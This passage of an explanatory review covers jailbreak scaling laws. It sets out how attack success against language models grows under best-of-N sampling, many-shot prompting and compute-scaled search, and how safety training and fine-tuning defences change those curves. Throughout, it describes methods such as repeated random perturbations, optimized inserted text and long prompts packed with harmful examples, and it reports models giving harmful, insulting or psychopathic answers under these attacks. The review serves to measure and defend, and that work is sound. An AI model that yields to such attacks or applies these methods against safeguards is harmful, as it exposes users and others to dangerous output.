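A simple argument bounds the share of requests with p below 1/N. Each such request has at least about a 1/e (37%) chance of withstanding all N attempts, so their share can be at most about e times the failure rate, and therefore at most a constant multiple of N^(−b). Finding the exact share requires a Tauberian theorem, a type of result that infers a distribution from an average of exponentials.

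Together, the two directions mean that a long-run power law occurs if and only if the supply of hard requests follows a power law. If p is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, b is 1. The fitted values of b are below 1, which requires the density of p to grow without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard requests must be plentiful.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why p is distributed like this. One is that people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty. The other is that researchers are more likely to write about data that form a striking pattern. If either is right, b partly describes how someone chose the requests. However, requests that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each needed, and for most pairs of models the rankings had correlations of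 0.6 to 0.8.

The theorem applies only once failures are rare, so it does not explain everything in the table. Half the requests still failed on Gemini 1.5 Pro after 10,000 attempts, and at that failure rate −ln(ASR@N) differs considerably from the failure rate itself. The exponent of the failure rate rose from 0.10 over the first tenfold increase in attempts to 0.15 over the second. The straight line for this model therefore depends on the whole distribution of p, not just the part near zero.

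### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice for p because it is flexible and makes the average easy to calculate. Beta(u, v) has a density proportional to p^(u−1)·(1 − p)^(v−1), so it behaves like p^(u−1) near zero and b equals u. Its mean is u/(u + v). Its failure rate has an exact formula,

failure rate = Γ(u + v)·Γ(v + N) / (Γ(v)·Γ(u + v + N))

With u = 0.4 and v = 4, the mean p is 9.1%. The table compares this distribution with a set of requests that all have p = 9.1%.

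| Attempts | ASR@N with p from Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N with every p at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | over 99.99% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two models, but after 100 attempts per request, one still resists a quarter of the requests and the other resists almost none.

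In the Beta example, 30% of requests have a p below 1 in 100, 12% below 1 in 1,000 and 4.8% below 1 in 10,000. After 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, 26%, 11% and 4.2% of requests are still unanswered, so the share unanswered after N attempts is close to the share with p below 1/N. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unanswered.

### Why one model broke the pattern

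The jailbreak success rate against Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose faster than any power law allows. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request succeeded within the attack budget, so the data contained no requests with p near zero.

If the lowest per-attempt success probability p in a set is 1%, the failure rate after N attempts can't exceed 0.99^N, which is 37% at N = 100 and 0.004% at N = 1,000. The curve may look like a power law for a while, but beyond about 100 attempts it has to fall exponentially.

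Hughes and colleagues give Llama's final success rate as 94%, not 100%. The gap probably comes from their hand review, to which they also attribute Llama's apparent levelling-off at high N. This matters for the explanation because a request whose only flagged answer was a false alarm might have had a p near zero.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

If the distribution of p determines the curve, a forecaster can estimate that distribution instead of extending a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on artificial data where the exponent b was known. Their estimates of b had about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit, which needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much sampling to match that accuracy.

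In January 2026, Feng and colleagues used the same idea to build a forecasting method called SABER. They make a fixed number of attempts on each request, count the successes and find the Beta(u, v) that makes these counts most likely. They treat a request with no success in 100 attempts as evidence that p is small rather than as impossible, which avoids the error that made the earlier forecasts too low.

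Their preferred forecast uses the measured failure rate as an anchor:

failure rate at N ≈ failure rate at 100 × (100/N)^u

In the example with Beta(0.4, 4), the failure rate at 100 attempts is 26.4%. Multiplying this by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, gives an estimate of 10.5% at 1,000 attempts. The exact value is 10.6%. The formula doesn't need v, because the measured rate already includes its effect.

On real attacks, Feng and colleagues predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request. They report an average error of 1.66 points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction, both far below the 12.04 for a simple baseline. Each figure matches the percentage improvement stated beside it, so neither looks like a single-digit typo. Their summary on Microsoft's website repeats 1.66.

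The method also explains how the ranking of attacks can change as the budget grows. Success on one attempt depends on the mean of p, but growth at high N depends on u. For example, one attack might have p distributed as Beta(0.2, 0.8) and another as Beta(0.6, 5.4).

| Attempts | Beta(0.2, 0.8) | Beta(0.6, 5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 46% | 47% |
| 100 | 66% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 96% |

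The attack that succeeds more often on the first attempt works well on some requests and hardly at all on many others. The other attack is mediocre on most requests but leaves few with a p near zero. The same kind of difference would explain the reversal Feng and colleagues saw on GPT-4.1-mini, where the random changes used by Hughes and colleagues overtook the ADV-LLM method.

The forecast's accuracy is limited more by the number of requests than by the number of attempts per request. In a simulation with 159 requests and a true distribution of Beta(0.4, 4), Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per request gave nearly the same estimates as 1,000. But even if p were known exactly for all 159 requests, the estimate of u would have a standard error of about 0.04. An error of that size changes the forecast failure rate by about 10% of its value at 1,000 attempts and about 40% at a million.

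All of these figures assume that p follows a Beta distribution. With 100 attempts per request, a p of 1 in 1,000 and a p of 1 in 100,000 both usually give no successes, so they are hard to tell apart. The data show roughly how many requests are this hard, but the distribution of p among them comes from the Beta formula. The forecast depends more on this assumption as it extends from 1,000 attempts to a million.

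### A crossover to exponential growth

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) studies attacks that insert text optimized to weaken a model's refusals. Many answers were sampled from target models, including open models from the Llama and OLMo families, and judged by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Without inserted text, the jailbreak failure rate fell as a power law as the number of samples grew. With it, the failure rate on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to fall exponentially. On a stronger OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo 4.5, it stayed close to a power law even with inserted text.

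They describe both cases with one formula, in which C and μ are constants:

failure rate ≈ C·N^(−b)·e^(−μN)

The formula follows from the mixture theorem if the lowest possible p is 1 − e^(−μ) instead of zero, and the share of requests close to that minimum follows a power law. Each attempt then succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ), which contributes the factor e^(−μN). When μ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary power law.

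With μ = 0.01, every request has at least a 1% chance of success on each attempt. The exponential factor is 0.90 at 10 attempts, 0.37 at 100 and 0.00005 at 1,000, so the curve changes from roughly a power law to exponential decay at around 1/μ attempts. In this account, the inserted text makes even the safest requests somewhat unsafe. A strong attack would then be qualitatively more dangerous than a weak one, because repeated attempts would soon succeed on any request.

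Llama 3 8B's behaviour in the 2024 experiment also fits this formula, although the attack used only random changes. An attack may only need to be strong relative to the model to produce a crossover, even if it isn't clever.

### An exponent that drifts

In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), the physicist Marco Biroli disputes both the power law and this reading of the crossover. For the main experiment, Biroli attacked two open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection. The attack adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the request. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of 100 noisy versions of every request, fitted the formulas to these data, and tested them on a separate run of 10,000 attempts per request.

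Biroli's model assigns each request a barrier, E = −ln p, so a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a barrier of 4.6. The barriers follow a Gaussian distribution across requests, which makes p log-normal. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet been jailbroken are mainly those with a barrier above ln N. A Gaussian tail falls off faster further out, so each tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger share of the remaining requests than the last. The exponent therefore never settles at a constant value and eventually rises roughly in proportion to ln N.

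The exponent should drift somewhat even if p follows a Beta distribution. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the local exponent of the failure rate (the b that fits its fall around a given N) rises from 0.14 at N = 2 to 0.36 at N = 30, then levels off at 0.4. Under the other theory, the exponent would keep rising.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, Biroli found that the local exponent did not level off. Under a lenient judge, it was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.63 at 300, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Under a stricter judge, it was lower but rose just as steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures in this range, so one unusual request cannot explain the rise.

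The log-normal model also forecast better. The table shows the typical factor by which each formula, fitted to the first 100 attempts, mispredicted the failure rate between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, lenient | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen 3B, strict | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 7B, lenient | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 7B, strict | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

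The full model has five constants and each rival has two, but three of the five mainly describe the effect of sampling several answers to the same noisy version. With one answer per version, the curve depends almost entirely on the mean and spread of the barriers. Biroli also fitted the model to half of the requests and used it to predict the other half. With stricter labels, the model again clearly outperformed the Beta distribution.

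### Is the crossover real?

Biroli explains the crossover without assuming a floor. Any test set is finite, so one of its requests has the lowest p. Once N is well above 1/p for that request, nearly all the remaining failures come from it, and the failure rate falls exponentially. For the 3-billion-parameter model under the lenient judge, this happened after about 100 attempts, and the local exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100.

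To test the explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the common curve until its hardest request dominated, and the break came later in larger subsets. A floor that applied to every possible request would not move with the size of the test set. This is good evidence for the explanation in Biroli's own data, although nearly all the lenient judge's flags on the 20 hardest requests were false alarms.

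Biroli states that the model covers only random changes drawn afresh for each attempt, not optimized attacks, so it is not yet evidence about the attacks that Halder and colleagues studied. Optimized text could plausibly raise the chance of success on every request. The contrast between weak and strong models does not settle the matter either, because a strong model might have no floor, or its hardest requests might be so hard that the experiment ended before one of them dominated the results.

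One of the explanations looks unlikely, because if the 400 requests followed Beta(0.4, 4), the hardest would typically have a p of a few in 100 million. The exponential stage would then begin only after tens of millions of attempts. A crossover within a few thousand attempts therefore points either to a real floor on p or to a distribution with far fewer very hard requests than a power law with such a low exponent requires.

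### The older data against the newer theory

The 2024 success rates fit the log-normal theory less well. One can draw both curves through a model's success rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts and compare their predictions at 10,000.

| Model | Log-normal | Power law | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 51% | 50% |

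The power law is also closer for the other three models, though only just for GPT-4o mini.

Several problems weaken this comparison. The gap for GPT-4o is about 2.5 percentage points, or four of the 159 requests, which is no more than one standard error. The six models received the same requests, so their results are not six independent tests. The method of drawing the curves also favours the power law, because reshuffling a run that stopped at its first success moves that success earlier on average, which raises the middle of the curve but not its end. The hand review lowers the end.

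The two experiments also cover very different conditions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under the lenient judge, one standard deviation in the barrier multiplies or divides p by about 6, and for the 3-billion-parameter model by less than 2. A log-normal fitted to GPT-4o's first two points gives a factor of more than 20. The exponent drifts more slowly when the spread is wider, so a drift that is obvious on the small models could be hard to see on GPT-4o. Biroli tested random text changes like those of Hughes and colleagues, but with at most 100 versions of each request. The runs of 10,000 attempts all used internal noise.

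### What data would decide

Researchers could test whether a crossover comes from a floor by repeating an optimized attack on nested sets of requests, for example 400 and then 1,600 of the same kind. With a floor, the crossover would stay at the same N. With a power-law tail and b = 0.4, quadrupling the number of requests would typically make the lowest p about 32 times smaller, and so the crossover N about 32 times larger. With a log-normal as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter model, the crossover N would only about double.

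Determining whether the exponent drifts or stays fixed also takes more requests, because more attempts on the same 159 or 400 would mostly show how hard the last few are. Separating the two predictions for GPT-4o by three standard errors at 10,000 attempts would take about 1,400 requests. The experiment would also have to continue past the first success on each request, to measure p directly instead of reconstructing it from a single success.

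## How does the effect of examples in the prompt grow with their number?

Adding examples of a behaviour to a prompt makes a model more likely to continue that behaviour. Each further example has a smaller effect on the behaviour's negative log-likelihood, and this effect shrinks roughly as a power law in the number of examples. An attacker can use extra examples to raise the chance that each attempt succeeds, which repeated attempts leave unchanged.

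Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, the model will usually translate the next English word. The context window, the longest text a model can process at once, limits the number of examples. During 2023, the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 10 million.

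### Success rates on older models

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported that filling a long prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way. The paper tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
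|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues report that, overall, the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256, though some behaviours appeared with fewer shots. When the examples showed an assistant insulting its users, Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256.

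Another part of the team repeated the work with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of them against Claude 2.0. The best attack HarmBench's creators had tried on that model had a 2% success rate.

### The many-shot law

For m shots, the law is

average negative log-likelihood = C·m^(−s) + L

L is the floor that the curve approaches as the number of examples in the prompt grows. C is the curve's height above that floor after one example, because m^(−s) equals 1 when m is 1. The exponent s sets how fast that height shrinks as m increases. The curve is an ordinary power law if L is zero, but it flattens as it approaches the floor if L is positive.

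For a yes-or-no question, L can be close to zero. A negative log-likelihood of 0.01 means that the model gives the unwanted answer 99% of the time. A long answer can be worded in countless ways, so even a fully compliant model gives each exact wording a tiny probability. The harmful answers in these tests had negative log-likelihoods of several hundred nats, and only changes in that value are informative. A fall of 20 nats makes a given wording almost 500 million times as probable.

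The negative log-likelihood can show a change long before any sampled response succeeds. Suppose adding examples raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. A researcher who samples one answer to each of 256 requests will almost certainly see no successes in either case, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 9.2. Several such measurements at low m may be enough to fit the curve and estimate how many examples would make the attack work.

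For long answers, however, part of the fall may have little to do with willingness. The examples and the scored answers came from the same source, so a model could also learn their usual length, tone and layout. The success rates are therefore a necessary check, and they did rise.

The formula also gives an infinite value at m = 0, so when Anil and colleagues describe the height of the curve as the chance of success without examples, this can only be loosely true. They also tried a "bounded" version, C·(1 + m/m₀)^(−s) + L, which is finite at zero and nearly flat until m approaches the constant m₀. It fitted short prompts better, but they acknowledge that the extra constant may be the only reason.

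### Questionnaires about malign traits

Some tests used yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, narcissism and similar traits, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. With more than 128 examples of psychopathic answers in the prompt, all five models gave such answers nearly every time.

A curve on these questions shows how fast a prompt can shift a model's answers. It does not show that the model was psychopathic beforehand, and whether such curves can measure a disposition at all is a separate question. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on small open models and also tried harmless traits, such as an interest in science. Answers shifted toward these traits too, often after fewer examples because the models were more likely to give matching answers in the first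 place. In their question sets, "yes" matched the trait for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word.

### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of ordinary questions, covering logic, trivia and common sense. They tested the base model of Claude 2.0, before its safety training. The attack therefore probably uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, disabling that mechanism would also make the model worse at learning from useful examples.

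Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger exponent s on many tasks. A small difference in s greatly changes the number of examples needed. Cutting the part of the curve above the floor to a tenth of its one-shot height takes 316 examples if s is 0.4, but only 100 if s is 0.5.

Model size does not always have this effect, though. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues fitted a formula in which size changes only the floor and s is the same for every model. The formula accurately described the results on a test of common misconceptions and on school mathematics problems, but not on the psychopathy questions.

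### Safety training changes the height of the curve

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers, and of reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training made harmful answers less likely at any given number of shots. They raised the curve but did not reduce its slope.

The researchers then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them with up to 30. The height rose again while the slope and the floor stayed about the same. The models learned to give harmless answers without first seeing harmless examples, but harmful examples still moved them towards harmful answers.

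A worked example shows why a higher curve with the same slope only postpones the behaviour. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and L is zero. The values of C and s below are invented, and each entry is the chance of the unwanted answer.

| Shots | C = 3, s = 0.5 | C = 6, s = 0.5 | C = 12, s = 0.5 | C = 6, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 47% | 22% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
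| 64 | 69% | 47% | 22% | 12% |
| 256 | 83% | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| 1,024 | 91% | 83% | 69% | 35% |

If safety training raises C from 3 to 12, the chance after one example falls by a factor of about 8,000, but an attacker can undo the improvement with 16 times as many examples. The number needed for a 50% chance rises only from 19 to 300, even though the problem would seem to have disappeared in a test with short prompts. If training instead raises C to 6 and halves s, that number rises to about 5,600.

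Postponing the behaviour may be enough if the context window is short, but windows have grown, and Anil and colleagues found that combining this attack with another could lower the curve again. They concluded that a lasting defence must reduce the slope or raise the floor.

The evidence for a constant slope is weaker for long answers than for yes-or-no ones. In the insult tests, for example, negative log-likelihood varied by less than a factor of two over the whole experiment. Many curves look nearly straight over such a small range, and a large floor also makes s difficult to estimate.

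### An explanation from averaging

Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model of how the power law could arise. It uses a single attention head, a component of a language model that collects information from earlier parts of the text. The head averages summaries of each example, and the examples influence the answer only through this average.

With m random examples, the average differs from its long-run value h by an error ε. This error is zero on average and has a variance of V/m, where V is the variance among single examples. Treating the summary as a single number, let f be the chance of success as a function of the average. For small errors,

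f(h + ε) ≈ f(h) + f′(h)·ε + ½·f″(h)·ε²

Averaging over possible sets of examples removes the middle term, because ε is zero on average. The last term becomes f″(h)·V/(2m). The gap between the expected chance of success and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m, a power law with an exponent of 1. Negative log-likelihood has the same exponent if that limit is above zero.

The paper also reaches the same result another way. An attention head usually gives some weight to a marker at the start of the text, and the marker's share of the total attention weight shrinks roughly as 1/m as the number of examples, m, grows.

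Both mechanisms are plausible, but nobody tested whether either one operates during the attack. Both also predict an exponent of exactly 1 for every model, so they cannot explain why larger models had steeper curves.

### Examples as evidence

Another explanation is that each example changes the model's implicit estimate of which task it is supposed to do. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*.

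Suppose there are two possible tasks, answering harmful requests and behaving like a normal assistant. Before any examples, the first has probability ρ. A harmful answer has probability P₁ under the first task and a lower probability P₀ under the second. If the examples are independent given the task, m harmful answers in a row have probability P₁^m under the first task and P₀^m under the second. Bayes' theorem then gives

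odds of the first task = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (P₁/P₀)^m

The chance that the next answer is harmful is the average of P₁ and P₀, weighted by the updated probabilities of the two tasks:

P = [ρ·P₁^(m+1) + (1 − ρ)·P₀^(m+1)] / [ρ·P₁^m + (1 − ρ)·P₀^m]

A real example may count for more or less than one full update, so Arora and colleagues multiply m by an efficiency K, which they estimate from the data.

For instance, let P₁ be 90%, P₀ 1%, K 0.1 and ρ one in a thousand. The chance of a harmful answer is then 1.1% with no examples, 8% with 10 and 80% with 20. The two tasks become equally likely after about 15 examples. If safety training lowers the initial probability ρ a thousandfold, to one in a million, they become equally likely after about 31, so the attacker needs only about 15 more examples.

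In this account, training that changes only ρ delays the behaviour, and a lasting defence has to change P₁, P₀ or K. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and behave safely. The fitted ρ for unsafe behaviours was lower after training, but with enough examples the harmful task still became the more probable one. This agrees with the finding that safety training changes the height of the curve but not its slope.

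More fine-tuning might have a larger effect. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data and found that enough fine-tuning on one task also reduced the probabilities the models gave to correct answers on the other tasks. They suggest that ordinary safety training may be too brief, compared with pretraining, to have this effect.

### Bayesian law or power law?

Arora and colleagues compared the formulas on their artificial data and on seven open models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Each error below is the typical error in predicted probability divided by the average probability.

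| Formula | Artificial data, whole curve | Artificial data, forecast from the first 5% | Seven real models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve in ln m | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

All four formulas describe a complete curve about equally well. On the real models, the difference between the Bayesian law and the power law was not statistically significant. On the artificial data, a simplified version of the Bayesian law with fewer constants forecast best. The full version forecast worst, with an error of 0.182, so the advantage may come from the simplification as much as from Bayes' theorem. Arora and colleagues say that the results do not prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

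They also argue that the averaging model must be missing the real mechanism, because it predicts a plain power law, while real curves level off at both ends. The small differences in the last column give this objection only modest support. The objection also does not apply to the mechanism based on the start marker, because that marker's share of attention has the form 1/(1 + m/m₀), which is finite at m = 0, like the bounded power law with s = 1.

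A simple Bayesian learner gives every example the same weight, but in real models later examples seem to count for less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the evidence grow more slowly than m:

log odds of the unwanted answer = starting value + g·m^t

Here g is the strength of the evidence and t is between 0 and 1. The answers flip when the log odds reach zero. If the starting value is negative, that happens at

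m = (−starting value / g)^(1/t)

Doubling the initial deficit doubles the number of examples needed when t = 1 and quadruples it when t = 0.5, as doubling C did in the worked example. How many more examples are needed to elicit the behaviour after safety training therefore depends on how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's answers on data left out of the fit. Its predictions of where the answers would flip correlated at 0.97 with the observed points. The omitted data differed in the strength of "steering", which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity, not in prompt length. The test is therefore good evidence that steering changes the starting value while examples add to it, but weaker evidence that the formula can forecast results for longer prompts.

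Long prompts could distinguish the theories. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, negative log-likelihood falls faster than any power law once the unwanted answer is very likely. But Anil and colleagues' curves for the psychopathy questions became straight on logarithmic axes at large numbers of shots, which favours the power law within the range they tested.

### Defences that change the slope

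Later work found that fine-tuning can flatten the curve. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks followed by appropriate answers. On three of their four test sets, the slope became flat or slightly reversed, so adding examples to the prompt no longer made a harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, adding examples still made a harmful answer more likely.

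Fine-tuning had a large effect on the model's actual answers. With 48 examples of insults in the prompt, the original model gave an acceptable reply only 3 or 4% of the time, depending on which of two judge models assessed it. After fine-tuning, the figure was 97 to 100%. The fine-tuned model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before and refused fewer harmless requests. In ordinary long conversations, however, the judges tended to prefer the original model's replies.

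Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had failed because their training data included attacks in varied formats. The length of the training prompts may also have mattered. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 65 examples, more than in any of their tests, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested on up to 30. The two results are compatible, since training may flatten the curve only over the lengths it covers.

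Ackerman and Panickssery could not test much longer prompts because their context window was 8,192 tokens. For the test set where the curve was still falling, they estimated that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Many newer models can easily fit a prompt of that length.

Developers can also change the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 with a 205-shot attack, which succeeded 61% of the time without any change to the prompt. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start reduced this only to 54%. This is unsurprising on the Bayesian account, since 20 examples of refusal are little evidence against 205 of compliance. Placing written warnings before and after the user's text reduced success to 2%, and the rate stayed low at every prompt length they tried. They did not measure whether the warnings made the model less helpful.

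### Measurements from 2026

Harmful examples still affect newer models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that accept images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives success rates for the paper's text attacks.

| Examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% |
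| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% |

These rates are not directly comparable with those for Claude 2.0, because Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the examples and the final request in other ways. That is probably why the attack sometimes worked with no examples. The rise from the top row to the bottom is better evidence of what the examples contributed.

Zhang and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which every harmful example adds the same amount to the log odds of a harmful mode. They fitted a logistic formula based on this idea that also included the attack's strength and the examples' variety. It predicted success rates left out of the fit with an average error of about 3 percentage points.

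However, the assumption of equal weights looks doubtful. For GPT-5.4, the first four examples raised the log odds of success by 1.2, and the next eight raised them by only 0.8. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the increases were 0.9 and 0.5. These results better fit Bigelow and colleagues' version, in which each further example counts for less.

The experiment used at most 12 examples and did not measure negative log-likelihood, so it cannot determine s for these models. It is therefore unknown whether newer safety training has flattened the many-shot curve or only raised it. Finding out would require testing the same model before and after safety training with hundreds of plain examples.

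## Do the attack laws carry over to other attacks, other models and stronger defences?

Attack success usually still rises smoothly with the budget when the attacker searches adaptively, when the budget is measured in computation, or when the target model is defended. The formulas and their constants carry over much less well, because they change with the attack, the target's training and the judge used to score success.

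### Computation as the budget

Some attacks can take much more computation per attempt than others. For example, one attack sends a fixed text, while another runs a second model to write every prompt. Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic calculations, lets us compare both on the same scale.

If every attempt uses the same amount of computation, measuring the budget in computation instead of attempts only rescales the horizontal axis. A power law keeps its exponent b, and only the constant a changes. The exponent changes if later attempts use more computation. For example, if an attacking model rereads all its failures before each new try, the hundredth attempt could use 100 times as much computation as the first. Total computation would then grow roughly as N², where N is the number of attempts, and an exponent of 0.4 in attempts would become 0.2 in computation.

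Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four families of attack by computation. The families were optimization of the attacking text, prompts that a model refines itself, repeated sampling, and genetic search, which combines and alters the best prompts found so far. They fitted a saturating exponential to the results. The usual form of this curve is

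success = S·(1 − e^(−F/F₀))

where F is the computation spent, S is the ceiling, and F₀ is the computation needed to get 63% of the way there.

A saturating exponential and a power law can agree closely at small budgets and diverge at large ones. In the invented example below, the exponential has S = 90% and F₀ = 100 units, and the power law matches it at 10 and 100 units.

| Computation | Saturating exponential | Power law |
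|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 57% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 97% |

On the first curve, a tenth of the requests stay safe at any attack budget, whereas on the second the attack eventually succeeds on nearly all of them. An experiment that stopped at 1,000 units could easily miss this difference.

This formula would describe the average over many requests exactly only if a share S of them were equally hard and the rest impossible. That is unlikely, because per-attempt success rates varied widely in the repeated-attempt experiments, so the formula is safest as a summary of the budgets tested.

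Wang and colleagues found that prompt-based attacks tended to use computation more efficiently than optimization-based attacks. When they started both kinds from the same point, the prompt-based updates made more progress. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harms.

Some attacks stop improving with more optimization. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) optimized attacks against a small Qwen2.5 model and then tried them on the larger Qwen3-8B. Success rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%, presumably because further optimization was improving the text for the smaller model.

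### Larger models

Increasing a model's size alone does not reliably protect it from attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study led by the research organization FAR.AI, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the models were classifiers, such as spam filters, because a wrong label clearly shows that an attack succeeded.

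On film reviews, an attack that added optimized text fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task about word lengths, size made no apparent difference. The computation spent on the attack had a much more regular effect than model size, and success rose smoothly as it increased, across models, sizes and types of attack.

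Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. The table shows this amount for three Qwen2.5 chat models, in trillions of operations per request.

| Parameters | Optimized text | Rewriting by a second model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |

Going from the smallest model to the largest multiplied the compute needed by 20 for optimized text but only by 2.8 for templates. Much of this difference comes from the compute used per attempt. Optimizing the text means running the target many times per step, which takes far more compute when the target is large. A template attempt needs only one answer from the target and a verdict from a judge model, whose size stays the same. The largest model was also somewhat more resistant to optimized text, with success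 after ten steps falling from 99% to 73%. With templates, success fell only from 99% to 94%.

Training can change the curve even when model size stays the same. Tulu 3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters, and its developers released a version from each of its four training stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all four versions with templates.

| Version | Computation for 50% success | Success after ten attempts |
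|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52 | 50% |
| Then DPO | 41 | 67% |
| Then reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 26 | 90% |

The last two stages improved other abilities but removed some of the protection gained in the first. A developer who measured the curve after supervised fine-tuning and then released the final version would have considerably underestimated the risk.

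Training aimed at safety also had uneven effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. Against rewriting by a second model, the original was safer than the safety-trained version at low budgets but less safe at high ones. Against optimized text, the safety-trained version was less safe at every budget, perhaps because its training had used attacks in ordinary language.

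### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Adversarial training means attacking a model and then training it on the attacked examples. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation than smaller ones to reach the same protection.

Models of every size that were trained against a strong attack also became more resistant to a weaker one. When the researchers moved the attacking text slightly within the prompt, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones lost more of it. When they moved the text to the beginning of the prompt, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

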